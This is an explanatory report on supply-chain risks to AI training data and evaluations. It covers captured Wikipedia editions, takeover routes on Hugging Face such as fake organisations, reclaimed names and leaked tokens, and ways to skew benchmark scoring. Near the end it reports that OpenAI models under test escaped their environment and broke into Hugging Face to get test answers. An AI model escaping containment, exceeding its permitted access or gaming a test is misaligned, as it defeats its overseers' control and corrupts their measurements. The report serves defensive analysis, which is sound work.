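A change to a dataset may also reach users more slowly than a change to software. Computers began to install the malicious version of Axios almost immediately, but dataset users may keep the same copy for years. Olmo 3's report gives cut-off dates of March 2023 for its Wikipedia text and April 2023 for its arXiv papers. Anyone who gained control of those sources later would have been too late to affect the model, but any poison already in the copies would have stayed there.

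The XZ attacker could also test the backdoor on their own machine before releasing it. Someone who poisons a dataset can experiment on small models, but they can't test the poisoned data in another company's training run, which includes other data and later training stages. Trying to produce a reliable effect on a particular commercial model would therefore be a considerable gamble.

Small developers are more exposed because many fine-tune a model on a ready-made dataset, which they may never filter. They are in much the same position as the Linux distributions that packaged XZ, and a dishonest maintainer could predict fairly well what data their models would learn from.

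## Has a public source of training data been captured from within?

Wikipedia is the best-documented case of people gaining authority over a public source of training text by taking part in it for years. One group controlled the Croatian edition for about a decade. Investigators also found organised abuse on the Chinese and Arabic editions, and a banned user nearly became an administrator of the English one. These people wanted to control what others read or who could edit, and there is no sign that any of them wanted to influence an AI model. However, developers train language models on the same articles.

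### How editors become administrators

Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, so nobody needs special authority to add false text. Keeping it there is harder, because other editors can remove it. Administrators can block accounts, protect an article so that fewer people can change it, and delete pages. An administrator who wants a false claim to last can use these powers against the people who would correct it.

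Some volunteers have further powers. Bureaucrats can appoint and remove administrators. Checkusers can see technical data about accounts, such as their internet addresses, to look for sockpuppets. Stewards, whom volunteers elect, have powers across all the language editions. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site, usually leaves each of the 300 or so editions to write its own rules and choose its own administrators.

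Candidates for Wikipedia administrator usually apply in a public discussion, where other editors question them and vote. In *Requests for adminship/Giraffer* (2025), a candidate on the English edition who had been active for more than four and a half years won by 221 votes to none. The Chinese edition requires candidates to have made at least 3,000 edits, according to Fast Company Middle East's *The war over Chinese Wikipedia is a warning for the open internet*. As in open-source software, voters judge a record of past work and may not know the candidate's real name.

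### Croatian Wikipedia

The Croatian and Serbian editions of Wikipedia both started in February 2003 and have about the same number of readers, but only the Croatian one fell under the control of a small group. For *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) interviewed 15 people to find out why. They found that the Croatian edition's founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007 and a second generation of administrators took over. For a time, one of the new administrators was almost the only active bureaucrat, so newcomers could gain authority only by getting along with those in charge. Another built a personal following and coordinated with allies in private chats. According to a steward, this administrator installed friendly colleagues and two checkusers, one of whom later fabricated technical data. The group also used sockpuppets to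 rig elections.

Unlike Jia Tan, these people may not have planned a takeover when they joined. They appeared to be "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", according to the Foundation's 2021 assessment, quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*.

From at least 2011 to 2020 the group rewrote history to suit the Croatian far right. Croatia's fascist regime ran a concentration camp at Jasenovac during the Second World War, but between 2017 and 2020 the article on the camp called it a "collection and labor camp". An administrator blocked one editor who complained of far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. Others deleted unwelcome edits over small points of language or style.

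In *Croatian Wikipedia*, an article for the Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, Smallbones (2021) recounts that editors had complained about the group since about 2007 and newspapers had covered the story since 2010. But Croatian Wikipedia had no written procedure for removing an administrator. In November 2020, a discussion open to editors from every edition led to a global ban on the group's leader, Kubura, who had used what one participant called an "army of socks" (extra accounts run by the same person).

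The Foundation then commissioned an outside expert, whose June 2021 report concluded that the group had captured the project. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, told Smallbones that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks" of splitting one language community into several Wikipedias. By then editors were rewriting articles and some who had left were returning, but the expert warned that the banned administrators could come back under new names. A newer administrator told Kharazian and colleagues in 2022 that keeping out vandals still took much of the time needed to write rules.

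Serbian Wikipedia opened up its leadership early. One of its founders recalled offering administrator powers to anyone who stayed and edited for a month, and bureaucrat powers after two. This produced a large and politically mixed group that no faction could dominate. The edition also adopted rules for removing administrators and limited voting to accounts that were at least three months old and had made enough recent edits, which makes it harder to rig an election with new sockpuppets.

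The comparison is persuasive, but it relies on a few people's memories, including those of a founder describing his own edition's success. Serbian Wikipedia also had more active editors than the other edition, averaging 318 a month against 181. Giving out administrative powers as freely as Serbian Wikipedia did would be dangerous in a dataset project, where anyone with write access may be able to publish a bad version alone. On Wikipedia, by contrast, one administrator can publicly undo what another has done.

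Small Wikipedia editions are especially easy to dominate, and half of all editions have fewer than ten active contributors. An American teenager who barely knew Scots wrote most of the Scots edition. Fast Company Middle East reports that even the Japanese edition, the second most visited, had only about 41 active administrators in 2021, and that many of them protected nationalist accounts of the Second World War. Yumiko Sato, who has studied the edition, blames a "dysfunctional community" of bullies and bystanders, not an organised plot.

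### Chinese Wikipedia

On 13 September 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven users of Chinese Wikipedia and removed administrator powers from 12 more. Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021) quotes Maggie Dennis, a vice president of the Foundation, on the "infiltration of Wikimedia systems". The investigation took about a year and centred on Wikimedians of Mainland China, a group of about 300 users that the Foundation didn't recognise.

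The group formed in 2017. A former editor told Fast Company Middle East that several editors who favoured Beijing's point of view won election as administrators that summer, and that sockpuppets cast unusual bursts of votes for such candidates. The candidates didn't need false identities; Techyan, an administrator whom the Foundation later banned, had been editing since his early teens. Members of the group also canvassed for votes outside Wikipedia, and the Chinese edition had no guideline against this until 2020, according to The Signpost's *New CEO, new board members, China bans* (2021).

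Local editors had already tried and failed twice to remove Techyan as an administrator, according to a contributor to The Signpost (2021). The Foundation stepped in largely because editors were in danger. Three members of the group had beaten up a fourth after a meeting in Beijing in January 2018. Global Voices' *Behind Chinese Wikipedia user ban* (2021) shows a 2021 chat in which members discussed reporting Hong Kong editors to the national security police.

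Many people assumed that the Chinese government was behind the group, but Dennis said there was no evidence of this. Fast Company Middle East found that the editors' motives were more personal. They agreed with Beijing on many subjects, enjoyed their influence on Wikipedia, and could more easily avoid the government's attention by defending its views.

The group replied that mainland editors could not have captured the Chinese edition because they were only about a third of its community. This defence is weak, since a third of the editors can win elections if they vote together and most of the others don't vote. The group's complaint about the process is stronger. An administrator who had lost their powers wrote in The Signpost (2021) that the Foundation would not explain its reasons or accept an appeal.

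The Chinese edition lost about a third of its administrators through the action, and its editors suspended elections for three weeks while they devised a better process. The Foundation had been slow to respond to years of complaints, and its trust and safety team had no fluent Mandarin speaker during the investigation. Techyan and other banned editors started a rival encyclopedia from a copy of Chinese Wikipedia, which they intended to make available in China by obeying the censors.

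### Eostrix

English Wikipedia has many more experienced editors to examine a candidate for administrator, but in October 2021 they were about to promote a banned user. The candidate, Eostrix, had spent two years on the site and made 22,000 edits. Wikipedia's *Requests for adminship/Eostrix* (2021) shows 123 votes in favour and one against when the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that handles serious misconduct, blocked the account. The committee had concluded that the banned user Icewhiz was secretly running it.

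Of the four episodes, this one is the most like the long infiltration of XZ Utils. The election did not look suspicious, because near-unanimous votes are normal on the English edition. Seven of the eight serious applications there up to late September 2021 had won at least 95% support.

Artoria2e5, Bri and colleagues (2021) report in *The sockpuppet who ran for adminship and almost succeeded* that one committee member had pursued the suspicion for some time. Several editors then proposed that checkusers examine every candidate. Others objected that this would invade privacy and wouldn't have exposed Eostrix anyway. Checkusers are good at catching careless people, but someone patient can evade them by using a separate device and internet connection for each identity.

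The committee published little evidence and did not decide unanimously, so outsiders can't be sure it was right. Members of a discussion site noticed that both Eostrix and Icewhiz wrote "all be it" for "albeit". Someone claiming to be Eostrix denied the charge on the same site, and Icewhiz would neither confirm nor deny it.

Readers of the Signpost estimated how much effort the attempt had taken. One allowed two minutes for each of the 22,000 edits and got more than 700 hours, or about four months of full-time work. Another pointed out that only about 8,500 of the edits were to articles and that software had made 84% of those, which left 48 hours of writing. The second estimate leaves out the discussions and maintenance work that helped impress voters, but an attacker with good automated tools could still build a respectable record much faster than the number of edits suggests.

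Stopping Eostrix took less effort than the other interventions. It still took up a lot of volunteers' time, but the account had never had an administrator's powers, so there was no damage from their misuse to repair.

### The disputed Saudi case

On 6 December 2022 the Wikimedia Foundation banned 16 editors in the Middle East and North Africa. It said that users with "close connections with external parties" had been editing in a coordinated way to advance those parties' aims. Kolbe, Rasberry and colleagues (2023) report in *Wikimedia Foundation ousts, bans quarter of Arabic Wikipedia admins* that six of the editors worked mainly on Persian Wikipedia and ten on Arabic Wikipedia, and that those ten included seven of the Arabic edition's 26 active administrators. The Foundation didn't name the outside parties or explain how the editors had won their positions.

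A month later two campaign groups, DAWN and SMEX, offered an explanation. In *Saudi Arabia government agents infiltrate Wikipedia sentence independent Wikipedia administrators to prison*, DAWN claimed that the banned users were 16 Saudi administrators who had acted as government agents. It connected the bans with the imprisonment of two Saudi contributors, Osama Khalid for 32 years and Ziyad Alsufyani for eight. The news agency AFP said in a report on NDTV that it could not independently confirm the sentences.

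The Foundation replied that the claims contained "material inaccuracies". It said that its investigation had not found that the Saudi government infiltrated Wikipedia, that the banned users were very unlikely to all live in Saudi Arabia, and that the bans were unrelated to the arrests. DAWN had made mistakes. Only seven of the 16 banned users were Arabic Wikipedia administrators, and *Coverage of 2022 bans reveals editors serving long sentences in Saudi Arabia* (Kolbe and JPxG, 2023) adds that both prisoners had lost their administrator powers through inactivity years before their arrest.

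SMEX objected that the Foundation had not denied any specific allegation or published its findings. Kolbe and JPxG point out that the banned editors included three of the four founders of the Foundation's Saudi affiliate, and that two of the 16 had both bureaucrat and checkuser powers. If the Foundation's original statement is correct, some highly trusted people were serving outside interests, but it has not been proven that those interests were the Saudi government's.

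A government can also threaten someone a project already trusts, which other attackers usually can't do. Checking newcomers doesn't protect against this. In August 2021 the Foundation stopped giving access to private user data to most volunteers who live in places that have blocked its sites and whose address other people are likely to know. Kolbe and JPxG think this is too weak, since a government might discover the address later.

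The remaining Arabic editors voted 38 to 2 for a statement condemning the intervention, and said that losing seven administrators, including two who ran automatic maintenance programs, had set them back years. The Foundation had reason to keep its evidence secret, because publishing it could endanger people, but this meant that the editors had to take its judgement on trust.

### The effect on AI models

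None of these investigations measured what the edits did to a trained model. Fast Company Middle East mentions a study at the University of California San Diego in which a language algorithm trained on Chinese Wikipedia associated "democracy" with positive words such as "stability". Another algorithm, trained on the censored Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike, placed "democracy" closer to "chaos". An encyclopedia's slant can therefore affect a model trained on it, but the study compared two encyclopedias, not one encyclopedia before and after a takeover.

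More recent warnings explicitly describe Wikipedia as a way to poison AI. Hershkovitz cites the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation whose material has appeared in several language editions. Adding such material to the site, though, doesn't require an administrator's authority.

Authority could help an attacker keep the text there. An outsider has to time an edit so that it is still in place when someone saves the Wikipedia snapshot that developers train on, but the Croatian group kept its version of the Jasenovac article up for years. Anyone who trained a model on a 2018 snapshot of Croatian Wikipedia would probably have included that version.

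The same model's training data might also have included the English, German, French and Spanish articles, which all correctly called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp. These would probably have weakened the effect, at least for questions in those languages. The risk seems greater for local subjects that only the captured edition covers in detail.

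## How could someone gain control of a trusted repository on a model hub?

On Hugging Face, the people who run an account decide privately who else can change its files. An attacker could alter a trusted model or dataset by deceiving one of those people, finding one of their access tokens, or acquiring the name the files appear under. Security researchers have tested several such methods on the live site.

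### Who can change a repository

A Hugging Face repository belongs to either a personal account or an organisation, which is a shared account. An organisation's administrators give each member one of four roles, which Hugging Face defines as follows.

| Role | What the member can do |
|---|---|
| Read | See the organisation's repositories, settings and member list |
| Contributor | Create repositories and change only those |
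| Write | Create repositories, and change, rename or delete any of them |
| Admin | Everything above, and manage the members and their roles |

The contributor role is sensible for a newcomer because it doesn't let them change the datasets that gave the organisation its reputation. However, a dishonest contributor could still publish a new dataset under the organisation's trusted name. Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* explains that organisations on a paid plan can also divide their repositories into groups and give a member a different role in each. A volunteer project is less likely to pay for this.

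The admin role would be most useful to an attacker, because an administrator can add accomplices and restrict honest colleagues to read-only access. The Axios attacker had a similar advantage over the project's other maintainers on GitHub.

According to Hugging Face's *Managing organizations*, administrators can add people one at a time, send invitations in bulk or create an invite link. They can also let strangers ask to join from the organisation's public page, and then approve or reject each request.

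Someone who created a dataset may have no authority over it. In *Restoring edit access to Winoground*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, Tristan asked for help after losing the right to edit a dataset in Facebook's namespace. Tristan thought this had happened just after someone deleted all of Facebook's models and datasets from the hub, which Hugging Face then had to restore. A reply explained that an administrator at Meta, Facebook's parent company, had changed Tristan's role to read-only, and suggested opening a discussion to request edit access. This was more cautious than restoring access immediately, since an impostor could have written the same post. Jordan Harband had let an attacker back into the npm package "is" after hearing a similar story.

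### Proposed changes

According to Hugging Face's *Pull requests and Discussions*, pull requests work much as they do on GitHub, except that the contributor uploads the proposed files to a separate area of the project's own repository. People who copy the repository don't receive these files by default, and maintainers can turn pull requests off.

Members with write access can skip this step, and Hugging Face's guide doesn't mention any setting that would make them wait for a second person's approval. So one dishonest member or one stolen account may be enough to publish a new version.

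Write access also lets a member edit or hide anyone's comments on the repository and lock a discussion so that nobody can add to it. An edited comment links to its earlier versions, but hiding a comment is permanent and makes it unreadable to everyone. Maintainers need these tools to deal with spam and abuse, but someone with write access could use them to hide warnings, as the Axios attacker did on GitHub.

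### What an access token allows

Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three types of token. A read token can download whatever its owner can see, including private files. A write token can also change every repository that its owner can change. A fine-grained token can be limited to particular repositories, so an attacker who steals one can do less with it.

How much a thief can alter with a stolen write token depends on its owner's access. If the owner is a contributor who has uploaded one small dataset, the thief can alter only that dataset and whatever is in the owner's personal account. If the owner helps run several large organisations, the thief may be able to alter everything those organisations publish.

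Hugging Face recommends fine-grained tokens for any system in regular use, and in July 2026 it made them easier to create by adding preset permissions (*Fine-Grained Token Presets*, 2026). One preset is "Full Access", which a developer in a hurry might well choose. Organisations accept all three types of token by default. According to Hugging Face, those on paid plans can require fine-grained tokens or make an administrator approve each one. The approval rule exempts administrators' tokens, so it wouldn't stop an attacker who had taken over an administrator's account.

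Since June 2026, projects have also been able to publish from an automated build system without storing a token there (Hugging Face, *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). The build system proves its identity and receives a short-lived token. An attacker who breaks into the system later finds no lasting token to steal, but someone who can change the build instructions might still be able to publish through it.

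### Employees who joined the wrong organisation

In 2023 a security researcher known as threlfall_hax registered organisations on Hugging Face under the names of real companies. Employees of one company mistook the false organisation for their employer's and uploaded private models to it, according to PromptRiskDB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, which reproduces a record from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. As the organisation's owner, the researcher could read and alter those models.

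*Practicalities of Malicious Models* (5stars217, 2024), the researcher's own account, explains why this was easy. Anyone could register a company's name on Hugging Face if it was unused, even without a company email address. The researcher could then invite the company's staff, and the invitations looked official because Hugging Face sent them. Other employees searched for their company on the hub, found the false organisation and asked to join, and the researcher let them in and gave them write permissions.

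The victims here asked the attacker to admit them, whereas Jia Tan had to earn admission to XZ Utils. The victims also supplied genuine models, which are more convincing than anything a stranger could upload. The researcher added a remote-control program to one of the models, which otherwise worked as before. In a separate demonstration, the researcher used a publicly available tool to make a language model repeat false facts. A malicious attacker could therefore have run code on the company's computers or changed what its models said.

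PromptRiskDB classifies the case as an exercise. The researcher gained control only of what employees uploaded to the fake organisation, so a company's established repositories under its real name were safe. Companies that had never used the hub were most at risk, because their staff had no genuine organisation to find.

Hugging Face gives some organisations a verification badge. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* reports unauthorised organisations using names such as Facebook, Visa and SpaceX, and points out that users can easily overlook a missing badge. Programs that download models had no way to check for one. The researcher behind the 2023 exercise wanted Hugging Face to require a matching email address from anyone registering a company's name, and to show who had really sent an invitation. Organisations can verify that they own a web domain, but this doesn't help employees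 who don't notice that their organisation hasn't done so.

### Names that became available again

Programs usually identify a model by its account name and model name. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in 2025 that when someone deleted an account on Hugging Face, anyone else could register its name. The new owner could then upload a different model under the old model's name, and programs that still requested the original would receive the replacement.

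If the original owner deletes the account without transferring the model, those programs stop working until an attacker uploads something, and the errors might prompt users to investigate. Transferring the model to another account first can hide the problem, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. Programs keep working, so developers have no reason to update them. If the owner then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops, and the same programs begin to fetch the attacker's model without ever having shown an error.

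Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services whose catalogues include models from Hugging Face. Both still offered models whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that would give them access to the computer running it. When they deployed the models from the catalogues, the code gave them access on both services, though on Google's they reached only an isolated environment with limited permissions.

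The catalogues made the deception more convincing. Google displayed a green tick beside a model to show it had verified that the model could run on Vertex AI. A customer could easily have thought the tick meant Google had also checked who controlled the model.

The researchers also found thousands of vulnerable projects on GitHub, some well known. Several models on Kaggle, a data science site owned by Google, had the same weakness. Unit 42 tested only models, but Hugging Face names datasets the same way, so an attacker could presumably replace an abandoned dataset too.

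After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning its catalogue daily for models without an owner and blocking their deployment. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but wrote that the underlying problem remained for anyone who fetched models by name alone. It recommends that developers specify an exact version, which an impostor's repository would not contain, or keep their own copy of the model. Model signing, in which the maker adds a cryptographic signature that users can check, could also reveal that someone else had taken over a name.

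This attack doesn't involve deceiving a maintainer and most closely resembles the sale of polyfill.io, whose buyer acquired a domain name that many websites still trusted. An attacker who uploaded a working copy of the missing model with slightly altered weights might go unnoticed for longer than Unit 42's researchers would have, because the model would run no suspicious code.

### Flaws in the hub's own tools

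Maintainers may also trust changes that appear to come from the hub. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that attackers could hijack Hugging Face's automatic service for converting models between file formats. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu et al., 2026) reports that the flaw let an attacker impersonate the service's bot and tamper with other people's projects. Maintainers would have had little reason to suspect a change from Hugging Face's own bot.

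Gu and colleagues studied applications that people publish on Hugging Face and two other hubs so that others can use a model in a web browser. They found that when one of these applications on Hugging Face changed owners, login tokens created beforehand remained valid, so a previous owner could still access the application. These tokens are different from the ones maintainers use to publish files, so the flaw did not necessarily let the previous owner change the application's code. The researchers reported their findings to the hubs, and Hugging Face paid them $2,369 in rewards.

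### Tokens left in public

In 2023 the security company Lasso found 655 exposed Hugging Face tokens with write permission. Anyone who found one could have acted as a maintainer without deceiving anybody.

In 2026, another company, Truffle Security, searched about 815,000 dataset repositories for leaked credentials and checked with each credential's provider whether it still worked. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports that the search found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets. Of those credentials, 787 were Hugging Face tokens, including 237 with write access and 70 with administrator rights over organisations.

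Truffle Security sells tools for finding leaked credentials, so it benefits from alarming results, but its count is fairly reliable because it tested every credential. The count is probably too low. Ayrey writes that the company scanned every public dataset on the hub, yet Hugging Face advertised 1.5 million of them in July 2026, and about 145,000 of the scans did not finish cleanly. Truffle Security searched only datasets, so its figures can't show whether leaks have become rarer since Lasso's search.

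About 700 of the Hugging Face tokens had leaked elsewhere and ended up in datasets compiled from web text or public code. Another 63 belonged to people who had accidentally uploaded them to their own namespaces. One of these people administered several organisations that publish pretraining data and had left a write token in one of their datasets. The head of product at an AI infrastructure company had done the same in the company's benchmark. Researchers at two AI laboratories had exposed the tokens they used for uploading. Ayrey doesn't name these people or organisations, so outsiders can't judge how widely the affected datasets were used.

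The scan also found 349 working GitHub tokens, of which 223 allowed full write access to repositories. One belonged to someone connected to the official organisation for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to use other software. AI projects often keep their data on Hugging Face and their code on GitHub, so a thief could reach the same project with a stolen token for either site.

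Hugging Face scans every upload to a public repository and emails the uploader if it finds a working credential. Many people evidently ignore the email. For organisations on its Enterprise plan, Hugging Face also cancels any of its own tokens as soon as someone uploads them to a public repository. This doesn't protect volunteers on free accounts, or people whose tokens turn up in a stranger's dataset. However, anyone who finds a leaked token can now ask Hugging Face to cancel it, even if they have no rights over the account. This works well as long as an honest person finds the token before an attacker does.

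The scan found one credential that had spread to 1,131 datasets. It was a key for Infura, a service used by cryptocurrency programs, that someone had pasted into a conversation with ChatGPT. The conversation became part of WildChat, a public dataset of chat logs, and other people copied the key along with the rest of the text. The owner could make every copy harmless by cancelling the key, but no similar step would neutralize every copy of a poisoned document.

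The Dolma family of datasets, which includes Dolma 3, contained 28,110 working credentials. Credentials have recognisable formats, so they are much easier to search for than poisoned documents. The compilers may not have been looking for credentials, but if that many got through the filters, a few hundred ordinary-looking poisoned documents could too.

### The intrusion of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several company credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

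Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped from the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI later said in a technical report that a public dataset on the hub had contained 14 users' credentials with write access, and that one agent had found them.

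The agents used exposed credentials and software flaws, and none of the accounts describes them deceiving a maintainer, so the intrusion was not social engineering. It still matters because every repository on the hub depends on Hugging Face's own security. Someone who controlled enough of its systems might be able to alter a trusted dataset without any of its maintainers knowing. The exposed tokens also show that the leaks counted by Lasso and Truffle Security can help a real intruder.

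Hugging Face issued its statement about public repositories only three days after the intrusion ended, while it was still assessing the effect on customers' data. OpenAI's later report is broadly consistent with that statement. The agents altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed a change there, but nobody released the change. They also stored stolen files in public repositories. The agents wanted test answers and had no apparent reason to poison anything, which is somewhat reassuring about this incident but not about attackers with other aims.

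Gu and colleagues mention an earlier break-in at Hugging Face, detected in 2024, that had exposed several users' secrets, such as tokens for other services.

### How common are malicious repositories?

A scan of 3.27 million model repositories in November 2026 found five malicious ones of the kind it was designed to detect, or about one in 650,000. Gu and colleagues found a higher rate among browser applications on three hubs, where 27 of 972,546 applications, or about one in 36,000, contained hidden code that gave an attacker access. Some of the 27 had been online for more than a year and had spread when other users duplicated them.

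The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the scans looked for different things in different kinds of repository. Both suggest that a repository picked at random is very unlikely to be malicious. But people don't choose at random, and one bad version of a very popular model could reach more computers than thousands of malicious uploads that almost nobody uses.

An unknown uploader can also become popular for a short time. In May 2026 someone published a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model and contained a program that stole passwords and other secrets from Windows computers. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in less than 18 hours, according to Expert Insights' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repository Racked Up 244,000 Downloads* (2026). HiddenLayer discovered it on 7 May and reported it to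 Hugging Face, which removed it. HiddenLayer reported that it had received over 244,000 downloads and 667 likes, figures that NHIMG's *Trending Hugging Face repos and infostealer loaders* repeats.

The number of victims was probably much smaller than the number of downloads, because some of the repository's popularity appeared to be artificial and downloading the files was not enough to infect a computer. HiddenLayer's *Malware found in trending Hugging Face repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter* advises anyone who ran either of two files on Windows to assume their computer was compromised.

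The attacker in this case imitated OpenAI without needing access to its repositories, so users could have avoided the fake by checking the namespace. But an imitation can also lead to the takeover of a real repository. HiddenLayer advised victims to replace the credentials stored on their computers, and if a victim maintained a popular dataset, the attacker might have obtained the token that controlled it.

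In 2024 the researcher who had impersonated companies on the hub predicted that attackers would start taking over popular repositories, as they had on npm. The researcher thought that many of the malicious models then on Hugging Face came from security testers and people hoping for rewards. None of the investigations described here reports an attacker taking over an established model or dataset on the hub to poison it. The scans would be a poor way to find such a case, though, because a model with altered weights and no malicious code could pass them.

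## What could a dishonest maintainer do to an evaluation suite?

The tests that might reveal a poisoned model are also files in open repositories that small groups maintain. EleutherAI, the group behind the Pile, maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which collects more than 60 standard tests in one program. According to EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), researchers have used the harness in hundreds of papers, and dozens of organisations, including NVIDIA and Cohere, use it internally. Someone who gained a maintainer's authority could change the scores of many models without altering the models.

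### Who writes and reviews the tests

Anyone can propose a test for EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness. The harness's *Your First Task* explains that a test can be a short configuration file that points to a dataset on Hugging Face, so the questions and answers may belong to someone outside EleutherAI. Unless the file specifies a fixed version, anyone with write access to the dataset could change an answer without asking the harness's maintainers.

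Under the LM Evaluation Harness guidelines, contributors should run each new test on a public model and compare the result with published results. This catches many mistakes, but some tests are hard for maintainers to check. For example, one release listed in ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lm-eval* added an outside contributor's questions in Spanish, Basque and Galician, and a reviewer who can't read Basque has to trust the contributor on those questions.

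In August 2025 an automated security check found that reviewers had approved 22 of 30 recent sets of changes to the harness, according to ecosyste.ms, a site that collects data on open-source projects. The other eight may have been trivial, but they suggest that people with write access could sometimes change the harness without a colleague's approval.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes five-week programmes in which volunteers helped expand Inspect Evals. In each, a project manager supervised five to ten engineers, who worked in pairs and checked each other's code on part of the data. If a model's score differed from the published one by more than 5%, someone had to investigate. To save money, contributors often ran only a random sample of the questions, costing up to $100 or covering 10–20% of the data.

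According to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, an AI reviewer now comments on each proposed fix before a person does, and contributors should raise a test's version number if their change could affect its results. Users can then see that they shouldn't compare old scores with new ones, as long as the contributor is honest about the effect. For tests that stay in their authors' own repositories, Inspect Evals' published list of checks doesn't include whether the answers are right.

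These scores matter to people who test new models for danger. The project's funding page on Manifund mentions running its tests before a testing exercise to confirm that the equipment works, and during one to check unusual results. Inspect, the underlying software, has more than 240 contributors of its own. The UK AI Security Institute reports that other government bodies have adopted Inspect and that Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, now builds all its new evaluations on it. Abbas and colleagues warn that central repositories could become "single points of failure", because an error in one would spread to everybody who uses it.

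### Wrong answer keys

Most simply, a dishonest maintainer could mark right answers as wrong. Honest mistakes in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of 2,500 very hard questions, show how much this can matter. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts and AI models check every question. They approved 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689.

Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after the corrections, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because AI models helped find and repair the errors, which could have favoured the answers that models tend to give. Some of the researchers also develop Alibaba's Qwen models, so they have an interest in how those models score. However, human experts made the final decisions.

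*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) examines tests in which models must prove mathematical statements in a form a computer can check. Two models solved none of 20 problems with proven faults, but after the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. Other faults raise scores. For example, one badly translated statement was easier to prove than the original. The two kinds of error can partly cancel out, so a normal-looking average doesn't show that the questions are sound.

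### Scoring code that favours some answers

A maintainer can also change how the program reads a model's response without altering any question or answer. In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that ran on the harness, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models were scoring much lower on MMLU than Meta had reported. MMLU is a test made up of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes running the same questions through three programs.

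The test's original code compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and counted the most probable letter as its answer. HELM, a program from Stanford, required the model to write the correct letter, so any other word counted as wrong. The harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, including their text. The instructions to the model also differed by a few words.

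| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower in the harness than with the original method, and fell behind Falcon-40B. GPT-NeoX-20B, which had barely beaten random guessing with the original method, scored about seven points higher. The harness's contributors then changed its method to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models.

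All three methods were reasonable ways to score a multiple-choice test. A dishonest maintainer could choose whichever one favoured a particular model and defend the choice in public without saying anything false.

Scoring programs can also fail in cruder ways. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes one that could read only 44% of a Qwen model's answers to a test of truthfulness and counted the rest as incorrect. Changing the format of the questions changed how many answers the program could read, and therefore the score. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of tests for AI agents, reports 219 flaws, concentrated in input handling and scoring. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a test. The researchers repaired two of the tests, OSWorld and WebArena, and after three rounds their automated attempts to cheat no longer worked.

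### Leaks, broken safety tests and malicious code

Someone with access to secret test questions could give them to a developer, whose model would score well by remembering the answers. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that leaked questions were generally easier for models and less useful for telling strong models from weak ones. Abbas and colleagues want a trusted central system for sharing private tests. It could prevent accidental leaks, but the people who ran it would be obvious targets for social engineering. Test answers are valuable enough that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to look for some.

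A safety test could also keep producing plausible scores after it had stopped measuring safety. If a program counted every unreadable response as a refusal, it would rate a model that wrote gibberish as very safe. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes a real bug in which a backup rule accepted any standalone capital letter as the model's answer, so it could count the word "I" as an answer even when the only options were A and B. The researchers' main program avoided this problem by checking each letter against the list of options. They concluded that the way a program extracts answers affects safety scores at least as much as what the model writes, though one bug is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

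Evaluators also run a suite's code on their own computers, so a malicious version could steal passwords, as the compromised npm packages did. The setup instructions in the UK AI Security Institute's package suggest keeping the key to a paid AI service in a file in the working folder. Some tests also run programs written by the model being tested. EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* page points users to an option that collects a model's answers without scoring them, partly for when running untrusted code would be risky.

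### Public votes

Some rankings have no answer key to alter. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site gives each model a score, ξ, chosen so that the following formula fits all the votes as closely as possible:

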